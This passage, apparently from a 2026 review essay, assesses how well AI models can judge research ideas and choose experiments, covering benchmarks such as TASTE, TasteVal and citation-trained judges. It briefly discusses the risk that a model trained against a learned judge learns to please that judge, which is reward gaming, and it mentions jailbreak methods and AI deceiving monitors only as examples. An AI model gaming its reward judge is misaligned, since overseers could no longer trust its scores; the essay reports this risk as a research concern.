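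The research record has gaps, but it can also be used to score judgment. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that reinforcement learning with automatic checks does not fit open-ended ideas, so they use citations to turn judging papers into a task that can be checked. From 2.1 million papers they built 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had received far more citations than the other. A model reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

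Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the more cited of two papers from 71.7% to 83.1%. The test papers were published after the training examples ended in 2024, so the gain can't come from memorizing their outcomes. It is less certain what the model did learn, because papers are cited for fashionable topics and convenient tools as well as for good ideas. The task is also easier than choosing which of two unfinished projects to fund, because a finished paper's abstract already includes the results.

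Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model writes several proposals, the judge compares every pair, and each proposal's share of wins becomes its reward. This replaces the missing automatic check with a learned one, which raises the danger that DeepSeek met: a model may learn to please the judge. *TIGER* (2026), which trains a model to match one researcher's taste, includes safeguards against this. Another model first rewrites each idea in neutral language, so that attractive phrasing earns nothing, and the reward takes the form

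R = taste score − penalties

with penalties for ideas that are unfaithful to the literature, unoriginal, infeasible, insignificant or incoherent. The safeguards make gaming harder, but models also assign the penalties, and no experiment enters the reward at any point.

AI companies have better records of their research than the public does. Their logs include failed runs, the order in which decisions were made, and the messages in which someone cancelled a project. Logs from AI agents add to these records. The scarcity of published failures is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that outsiders' models can learn judgment than to doubt that a frontier laboratory's own models can. These records help less with tacit knowledge, which rarely appears in the logs.

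Anthropic also argues from precedent, suggesting that taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. Models once couldn't explain why a joke is funny, work out what another person believes or solve linguistic riddles, but they later learned to. None of these skills has an obvious automatic check, and models learned them mostly from large amounts of text and general training, so a skill doesn't strictly have to be verifiable for models to learn it.

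The comparison has a weakness: the internet is full of jokes and discussions of them, and anyone can tell within seconds whether an explanation works, whereas research choices have few good written examples and take a long time to evaluate. People expect research taste to lag for these same reasons. Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that great research judgment cannot come from adding computing power and data, and would require a new idea such as a successor to the transformer. But it considers a stall unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far kept improving.

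### How good is human judgment?

All this would matter less if human taste were not very good to begin with. When Anthropic's benchmark builders first asked safety researchers to rate proposals independently, two researchers' preferences agreed only about 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose after discussion, and some of the disagreement may reflect different values rather than error. Still, if experts disagree this often, at least some of them must be poor at predicting which research will turn out well.

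Researchers in the field have also made large oversights. Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports an argument by Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen what its main component, attention, could do. If Douglas is right, the best people in the field failed for two years to choose an experiment whose components they already had. But hindsight makes such choices look easier than they were, and for each of these ideas, others surely looked as promising and led nowhere.

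Experience may even become a handicap. In zby's summary, Tam warns that a researcher who was right about everything from 2018 to 2024 may by 2026 just be matching old patterns. People would struggle to adjust because they get so little feedback. A scientist who finishes one major project a year sees how about 30 turn out in a career, while a model makes more attempts than that at just two questions in a single DeepSeek training step.

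The comparison with people supports both sides. People acquire useful taste from so few examples that large amounts of practice can't be the only way to learn it. A model that learned as efficiently would not need seven years of experiments, but current training does rely on many examples. Weak human judgment is also easier for AI to match, but it makes training a model to far exceed that level harder, because experts' verdicts are the main substitute when there is no score to train on.

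### Whether taste carries over from easy checks to hard ones

If models mostly practise on research that is easy to check, it matters a lot whether the judgment they learn carries over to research that is hard to check. A model might learn to choose well among data mixes, which can be scored in a day, and be no better at deciding whether a safety technique will still work on much more capable systems.

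Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied a simpler version of this question with a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained copies on the same number of prompts with the same method, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. One copy practised mathematics, with an automatic checker scoring its answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, with a reward model trained on human preferences scoring its answers. They then tested both copies on each kind of task. In the conversation test, another language model judged how often each copy's answers beat those of a fixed competitor.

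| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with automatic checks | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable mathematics carried over only partly to conversation. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a wider range of subjects, still didn't close the gap, reaching 30.3%. Training on conversation, however, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

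For research judgment, this suggests that some taste learned on tasks that are easy to check will transfer to tasks that are hard to check, though the gains may level off early. Training directly on open-ended questions with a learned judge might remedy that. Both inferences are tentative. The models were small, and the conversation-trained copy had an advantage because its reward and its test both measured what people like in an answer. Developers have enormous collections of human preferences about chat but nothing comparable for research directions, and the experts they would ask disagree more.

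Wang and colleagues tested whether lessons from one research setting help in another. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank possible changes to a small language model's training by how much each would help, first from general knowledge and then with records of experiments on four other models. Across five target models, the average correlation between its ranking and the real one rose from 0.63 to 0.73, so the records did help. But every setting was the early training of a small language model, with the same kind of easily checked score, so the experiment did not test whether lessons transfer to questions whose answers are harder to check.

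One of their cases also shows that using past lessons well can require knowing when they don't apply. Muon is a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. A simple statistical method that looked only for similar past experiments predicted that a Muon variant would help a model called Nanochat, because changes involving Muon had mostly helped in the other settings. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted almost exactly how much worse, without any of the records.

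Mathematics offers a larger but less controlled test. It is ideal for reinforcement learning because computers can check proofs, and AI now solves famous open problems. If that kind of training automatically produced taste, mathematics would be a natural place to see it. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds "very little evidence" that AI models "can ask powerful questions" or discover profound new fields. This is only moderate evidence against taste transferring easily, because laboratories reward models for proofs and hardly anyone has tried to measure the quality of their questions.

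People who train models disagree more about how far the trend will go than about the facts. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, said that if AI disappoints by 2036, the most likely technical reason will be that models failed to generalise. They would master whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment but keep failing outside it. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed about the risk and described a repeating cycle in which each new model catches up with people in some areas, and its users are then held back where its judgment is worse or it can't check its own work.

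A laboratory could test transfer more directly than anyone has so far by training a model on research choices that small experiments can score within days, then asking it to forecast the results of projects that began after its training data ends and took a year to resolve. If more practice on the quick choices kept improving these forecasts, the main argument for a lasting human advantage would be much weaker. A plateau like the one Yin and colleagues found would strengthen that argument.

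## Judging which idea is better before it is tested

In the simplest test of research judgment, a model picks the better of two ideas. It doesn't have to come up with ideas, design an experiment or interpret a result. Two definitions of "better" are common. One is based on what happened when people tried both ideas. The other is based on which idea experts prefer, usually because nobody has tried the ideas or because no single experiment would settle the matter. By both standards, some models have beaten experts and others have done little better than chance.

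### Predicting what happened

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used published results to build a test of predicting which of two methods performs better. They collected papers from leading AI conferences and had a language model extract descriptions of competing methods and their scores. A typical pair is two ways of tricking a chatbot into answering forbidden questions. The method that wins on more benchmarks counts as the better one. Both methods in a pair come from the same paper, because two papers may use different data or settings. College students then checked the test pairs against the original papers and corrected them. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

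This produced 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older ones for training. The main model, GPT-4.1, was trained on text up to June 2024, and every test pair included at least one idea published after that. A search program also gave the model related papers, all from before June 2024.

Without further training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly on about 52% of the pairs, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did about the same. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further on examples of the task), its accuracy rose to 77%. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 didn't just learn an easy trick hidden in the data, since a weaker model could also have learned one. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help.

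The 52% probably understates what the untrained models could do, because Wen and colleagues showed each pair of ideas in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Under this rule, a model that guessed separately for each order would score 25% on average, while one that picked an idea arbitrarily and stuck with it would score 50%. It is impossible to tell how close the models were to guessing without knowing how often they changed their answers.

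To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who study language models and gave them 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five people judged each pair, each spending nine minutes on average. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system on 29 (64.4%). Even a team of the best performers on each topic, chosen with hindsight, got only 27 right.

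With 45 pairs, luck alone can easily move a score by 14 percentage points in either direction. The contest is therefore fairly good evidence that experts find this task very hard, but weak evidence of how large the system's advantage is. The match also wasn't quite even, because the system was trained on 6,000 solved examples and the researchers received none. But people seldom get that kind of practice in real life, which is part of the argument for using a model.

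The system may have learned something superficial, such as a preference for complicated methods. Wen and colleagues checked for this by adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, which made little difference. They also had a language model propose hundreds of possible shortcuts, and kept 289 that they could test. The system's accuracy averaged 81% when a shortcut pointed to the right idea and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one. So the system relies somewhat on surface features, or on things correlated with them, but it is still usually right when they are misleading.

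### Smaller models and newer ones

A small model can learn this task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from about 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. As in the earlier test, an answer that changed with the order of the two ideas counted as wrong.

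The small model had an advantage, however, because its training examples came from the same leaderboards and years as the test pairs. Mule and colleagues also tested the models on newer methods from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The version that had scored 77% fell to 46%, level with GPT-5, and the best trained version reached 49%. That best version scored 67% on the conference pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, so some of what it learned carries over. Its explanations were often superficial, and it sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent" when neither description included a date.

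Models that weren't trained specifically for similar tasks have been getting better at them. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 18,438 pairs of complete machine-learning programs written by AI agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, while always choosing the more complex program would have been right 50.8% of the time. Foster and colleagues tested three frontier models on another set of programs, and the models scored between 65% and 67%.

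The newest results are higher still. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 AI-written ideas for changes to programs that compete on small machine-learning problems, such as predicting taxi fares. They ran each idea once and asked five frontier models to forecast the new score from the old program, the idea and the code that implemented it. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would get better or worse for 82% of the ideas, GPT-6 Astra for 76% and the open model Kimi K3 for 69%.

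Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts varied in accuracy. In a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, a close reading of the data shows that a request almost certainly succeeded if its giver is known. Claude predicted that adding a column for whether the giver is known would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual gain was 2.75. Another idea, for a program that identifies dog breeds, was to penalise large parameters ten times as heavily in one step. Claude expected this to lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

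Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to look reasonable on paper but make the score worse. That probably makes it easier to predict whether an idea will help or hurt than it would be in a laboratory, where people only propose changes they expect to help. The problems were also much smaller than training a language model.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with code changes that took effect only after the first fifth of the run. At that point, picking the run that was ahead would have been right for 46% of the pairs of runs that differed in the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which also read a description of the change, ordered all 36 pairs correctly. A perfect score on one set of closely related runs doesn't show that they would do as well elsewhere, but neither model had any special training for the task.

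### Predicting what experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with those of AI safety researchers on questions that no benchmark score can settle, such as whether it is more useful to study how AI systems might deceive their monitors or how to make the monitors cheaper. The earlier finding that two researchers agreed only about 53% of the time came from this project, and most of the work went into finding pairs of ideas on which the experts' preferences were worth predicting.

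Baig and colleagues took 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. They then used it to write 135 new proposals answering 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

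The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in their ratings after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which kept a few from dominating. This left 92 pairs, and for each one the benchmark treats the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer.

The estimate for human accuracy comes from the two researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with that person. Their scores implied the same preference 77% of the time. Agreement rises to 83% on pairs where a single other researcher had rated both proposals, but there are only 50 such pairs. Both figures describe experts judging pairs chosen for being clear-cut, so neither measures how often safety researchers can tell good proposals from bad ones.

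Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models scored between about 41% and just over 50%, close enough to chance that they may have been guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to think for longer.

Models fell short partly because they often focused on how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from view, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a better prompt could close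 some of the gap with people.

The models have to match the judgment of researchers who disagreed for several reasons, as their discussions show. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could eventually show who was right in those cases, but not in another 21%, where the two gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success. A model that failed to predict such a preference would not necessarily have worse judgment than the person who held it.

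Academic journals provide many more preferences. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned articles from eight fields into short research pitches, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. Models had to identify which of four journal tiers had published each article. In management, where random guessing would score 25%, 11 frontier models averaged 31.1%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. A model with only 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 4,479 past examples, scored 59.2%.

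Untrained models did much better at comparing two pitches than at sorting pitches into four tiers. GPT-5.2 picked the pitch from the higher tier 78.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before training and 84.3% after it. So the frontier models could already tell fairly well which pitch was stronger, and mostly went wrong in placing the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, assigned 87% of the pitches to the same tier. The editors had a milder form of the same problem, since they agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the tiers. Training added about 8 points at choosing the better of two ideas, far less than the four-tier results suggest.

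Gong and colleagues use journal tier as a proxy for quality, which is debatable. Standards also change, and a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 partly learned the standards of that period. It was right on 46.7% of the recent management pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent articles.

Citations are the main alternative, and Tong and colleagues used them to train the model described earlier. Baig and colleagues note that others have looked at citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Velocity lets researchers judge a paper after a year or so instead of a decade, but it favours crowded fields and methods that others can use immediately. Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on an author's connections and the journal's prestige, and that reviewers can't see them when they decide. Both points are true, but the second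 is partly an advantage, because citations reflect what happened after the decision, while a journal's acceptance mostly reflects what a few people thought beforehand.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Experts can misjudge which idea is better, and the best evidence comes from AI-written ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes an experiment in which researchers judged ideas from a language model to be significantly more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether those judgments held up. They had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a model. Reviewers scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared those scores with the ones the same ideas had received before they were carried out.

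| Change in score after the work was done | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures they ended up behind the human ones. Si and colleagues found that changes made while carrying out the ideas explain only a small part of the drop. In six cases, for example, the people doing the work replaced a human evaluation with an automatic one. Reviewers reading a proposal have to imagine whether it will work, and they were too optimistic about the AI ideas.

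The language models in that experiment are long out of date, so it is weak evidence about the quality of ideas that AI produces now. It is better evidence about how well people judge ideas. A model that perfectly predicted the human judges' first impressions would have chosen many of the wrong ideas. The same could be true of the safety proposals, because nobody has carried out both proposals in each pair to see whether the experts' favourites lead to better research.

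Wen and colleagues tested their system on unpublished research, using 35 ideas from this line of work. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on, dropped the ties and asked the system which had done better. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 80%. The result also doesn't show how much skill the task needed. If most of the new ideas had failed, for instance, always picking the existing method would have scored well.

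### Why the results differ so much

The main results are hard to compare because the tests differ in several ways. Two of the tests count a changed answer as wrong. For these, the table gives a range of scores for guessing, because the score depends on whether the guesser sticks with one idea.

| Test | Guessing | Experts | Best untrained model | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI methods from conference papers | 25–50% | 49% (45 pairs) | About 52% | 77% (64% on the 45 pairs) |
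| AI methods from leaderboards | 25–50% | Not tested | 61% | 77% |
| AI safety proposals | 50% | 77% | 60% | Not tested |
| Management pitches, four tiers | 25% | 42% | 39% | 59% |
| Management pitches, pairs | 50% | Not tested | 79% | 84% |

The most obvious difference between Fable 5 and the models that clearly beat experts is training. Those models had all seen thousands of solved examples, while Fable 5 had seen none. Its 60% is therefore evidence that this kind of judgment doesn't come automatically with general ability, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't learn it. The obstacle is the supply of examples. Ten researchers produced 92 usable pairs after a good deal of discussion, while conference papers yielded thousands.

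The highest score a model can reach also depends on the kind of answer it has to predict. Which of two methods did better on a benchmark is a fact, even if the measurement is noisy. When the answer is a preference that experts dispute, a model's score can't be much higher than the rate at which the experts agree with one another. On the safety proposals, scores can realistically range from 50% to somewhere around 80%, and Fable 5 got about a third of the way up that range.

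Leakage, in which a model has already read the results, could inflate some of the scores. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by selecting pairs by date, but only one idea in each pair had to be new. The leaderboard test includes many older methods, which GPT-5 may well have read about. Both GPT-5 and the trained models did much worse on the newer pairs, which is consistent with memory having helped them on the older ones. But the newer pairs also came from unfamiliar fields, which could also explain the drop.

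Published pairs are also a biased sample of the choices researchers face. Papers usually report a new method that beats an older one, while failed ideas tend to go unpublished. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it wasn't just favoring the newer one. But researchers write their descriptions after they know the results, and a finished method contains only the parts that survived testing. In a laboratory, the choice is often between two ideas that nobody has tried. The 64% on unpublished work, though uncertain, is probably a better guide to that situation than the 77% on published pairs.

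### Knowing when to trust a prediction

A judge who is right 60% of the time can still be very useful if a laboratory knows which predictions to rely on. The laboratory could act on the confident predictions and test the rest. This requires good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the predictions are right.

In Sehwag, Lau and colleagues' *SciPredict*, a test with 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, experts were much better than models at recognising which results they could predict without doing the experiment. Overall, experts answered about 20% of the questions correctly, and models between 14% and 26%. But experts were right on about 80% of the questions they considered predictable and 5% of those they didn't. Models were right only about 20% of the time even when they reported high confidence and considered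 the question predictable.

Models vary in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. On the pairs of machine-learning programs, Zheng and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy. In the management test, the human experts were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The fine-tuned models did much better, and across the eight fields they were right 94.6% of the time on the tenth of their predictions they were most confident about. GPT-5.5, without such training, was overconfident, with an average gap of 63 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Models seem to learn how confident to be from the same examples that teach them the task, at least on questions similar to the ones they were trained on.

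### What better guesses are worth

Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas, and one idea in each pair is better than the other. It has enough computing power for 100 runs, so it asks a model to pick the likely winner of each pair and runs only that one. If the model's accuracy is a, the laboratory runs 100a of the better ideas. A coin toss would give it 50, so the improvement is

100a / 50 = 2a

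| Accuracy | Better ideas among 100 runs | Compared with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1 |
| 60% | 60 | 1.2 |
| 77% | 77 | 1.54 |
| 100% | 100 | 2 |

By this measure, moving from 60% to 77% accuracy is worth as much as having 28% more computing power for experiments. But the calculation assumes that every run uses the same amount of computing power, that querying the model uses almost none, and that its accuracy on published pairs holds for the laboratory's own ideas, which is doubtful. It also counts an idea as a success if it is better than the other idea in its pair, even when both are useless. And because the laboratory never runs the rejected ideas, it won't find out which of its choices were wrong. It could learn the winner of every pair by running both ideas, but then it could get through only 50 pairs.

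The calculation also understates the value of selection because it counts all wins equally. Models usually make more of their mistakes on close pairs, where the worse idea is only slightly worse. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained was right on 71% of the closest pairs and 86% of those about twice as far apart.

Bansal and colleagues give a formula for how much a laboratory would gain by choosing the idea a model ranks first. If the model's predictions and the real results both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is r, that idea will, on average, achieve a fraction r of the gain that the best idea would have brought over an average one. For Claude Opus 5.5, r² was 0.49, so r is 0.7 and the laboratory would get 70% of the possible gain. With Kimi K3, it would get 36%.

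Under the same assumption, a standard result connects r with accuracy on pairs:

a = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%, close to what the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 achieved on published pairs. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.31, and 77% to 0.75. With 20 ideas to choose from, the best one is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than a typical one. A model with 60% accuracy would capture 0.58 of those standard deviations, and a model with 77% accuracy 1.40. Measured this way, the better judge is worth more than twice as much, because even a coin toss finds half the winners but gains nothing over the average idea.

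Real rankings may be less accurate than the formula implies. Zheng and colleagues' model was right on 61% of pairs, which under the formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 between its ranking of a longer list and the true order. The actual correlation was 0.23, and the model ranked the best program first only 31% of the time. One likely reason is that the pairwise test left out the most ambiguous pairs, while a list of real candidates contains many of them.

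## Choosing which experiment to run next

All the tests described so far gave the model a list of options, but a researcher in the middle of a project has no such list and could run almost any experiment next. The best choice depends on what earlier experiments found, how much computing power remains and whether the result would change what the team does next. Tests of this skill range from asking a model for a single next step to letting a group of agents work on a problem unsupervised for days.

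### One next step

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of its researchers, using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. In each session, a researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended question, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked out 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

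Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, luck could shift either figure by about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researchers had gone wrong, so, as it acknowledges, a win rate above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than they do. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote in Anthropic's article. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* nevertheless treats a score of 50% as the point where human taste is no longer better than AI's.

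Suppose a share s of researchers' decisions are like the detours and the rest are like the strong moves. Mythos Preview's overall win rate would then be

w = 0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

| Share of decisions that are detours | Model's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

On these figures, the model would match Anthropic's researchers only if they went astray in about two-thirds of their decisions. But Anthropic reports the 20% for its models in general, and Mythos Preview may have done better. If it won 36% of the strong moments, it would match the researchers if they went astray in half of their decisions. Neither set of decisions is a random sample, and many decisions are presumably neither detours nor strong moves.

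The 20% also makes Mythos Preview look much further behind the researchers than it is. A second researcher who was exactly as good as the first, but whose good and bad choices fell at different moments, would win 75% of the time in the worse half of the first researcher's decisions and 25% in the better half. If the two sets of decisions were more extreme than these halves, the second researcher's win rates would be further apart, but they would still add up to 100% as long as both sets were equally extreme. The models' win rates add up to 84%, which would put Mythos Preview somewhat behind the researchers. Anthropic could check this by showing the same moments to researchers who had not been part of the session.

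The judge also had to compare the researcher's step, whose outcome it could see, with a model's suggestion that nobody had tried. This probably raised the models' score on the detours, where the researcher's step had turned out badly, and lowered it on the strong moves, where the step had worked.

Anthropic argues that the test is relevant because daily research is largely a chain of such decisions. In a real chain, however, each choice changes the situation for the next one, and a model has to detect its bad steps and recover from them. Testing whether it can do this requires letting it run its experiments.

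### Forty hours of computing

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same problems and the same amount of computing power. They keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one as an example. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small model. Every language counts equally in the score, but the collection has nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to decide whether that is worthwhile, how strictly to filter out spam, and which of these questions to spend computing power on first.

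The person or model being tested only describes experiments and reads the results. A separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code and runs it on one H100, so programming skill hardly affects the comparison. An attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read the relevant literature beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

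The main measure is the compute multiplier,

m = C(expert) / C(model)

where C is the processor time needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. For that task, better choices are worth as much as a processor twice as fast.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since then. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

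This is the best evidence that AI can match experts at choosing experiments once someone has set the problem. The human standard was demanding because it used the best expert attempt on each task, while each model's figure averages six attempts. The results are uncertain mainly because there were only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs enormously from one task to another. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. They also checked whether separating the choices from the coding had distorted the results. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 with the separate coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the noise.

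Progress looks much slower when measured by the quality of the final result, which has doubled about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible if experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of processor time raises the score by the same amount. A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 would then finish ahead by only 1.2 times that amount. Better choices can therefore save more than half the computing power without leading to a much better solution.

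To see how original the experiments were, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a Claude model search the literature and classify 540 solutions that AI systems had submitted. Some tuned an existing recipe, many combined published components, and a few changed a component. None introduced a new component, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts found none either. But the human experts didn't invent any in these tasks, as 20% of their solutions tuned a recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component. Forty hours on a well-defined problem may just reward combining existing components skilfully, so TasteVal can't show whether people are still better at having fundamentally new ideas.

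The models worked differently from the experts. Older ones such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution. Newer ones kept finding improvements for longer. After the thirtieth hour, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Experts usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs and so rarely gave up on an idea halfway through. It was also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise.

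A model can think while an experiment is running without using extra processor time. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking instead of waiting, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. It also searched the literature more widely. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the increase could have been luck.

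### Choosing without a clear score

The TasteVal tasks give researchers a score on data of the same kind as the final test, which is an unusually good guide. In frontier research, people often have to build their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore repeated four tasks without the score, telling the models only roughly what they were aiming for. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so their performance might have dropped just as much.

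Both models responded by building their own test sets. Opus 5 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data were often poor predictors of the final score. Deciding what to measure is part of choosing an experiment, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

Good predictions can also replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study. The best models' accuracy is now about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. The compute multiplier is growing much faster, so most of the recent improvement in choosing experiments probably doesn't come from better prediction. It may come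 from responding more sensibly to results.

Foresight does help, however. Wang and colleagues ran a search over several rounds in which an agent could test only a fixed number of its ideas. The best improvement found was 15.8% larger when the model selecting the ideas had lessons from earlier experiments on the same system, and 11.6% larger when the lessons came from other systems. Foster and colleagues propose letting the selecting model run small pilot experiments before it commits the main budget, as a compromise between predicting and testing.

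### Experiments that models devise themselves

TasteVal gives models a problem to work on, whereas *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) lets them decide what to investigate. Kanke gave six frontier models seven papers on language processing, all published in August or September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for them to find and copy. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments that could show whether a direction deserved a larger study. Before any of the experiments ran, the model set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies, in which two drafted experiments, one criticised the drafts and one made the final selection.

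Another AI agent then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, spending at most 45 minutes on each. After two AI judges had checked whether each experiment was new, three AI auditors judged whether it was sound and how valuable it was. Three AI reviewers later assessed how obvious it was.

| | Number | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments proposed | 415 | 100% |
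| Sound, valuable and new | 194 | 47% |
| Also non-obvious and beyond the original paper | 73 | 18% |

Single researchers spent an average of less than $8 for each experiment that was sound, valuable and new, including the cost of running the experiments that weren't. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met this standard, compared with one in five from the two smaller ones. Teams did slightly better than single researchers, but the difference could be due to chance, and they cost 50% more.

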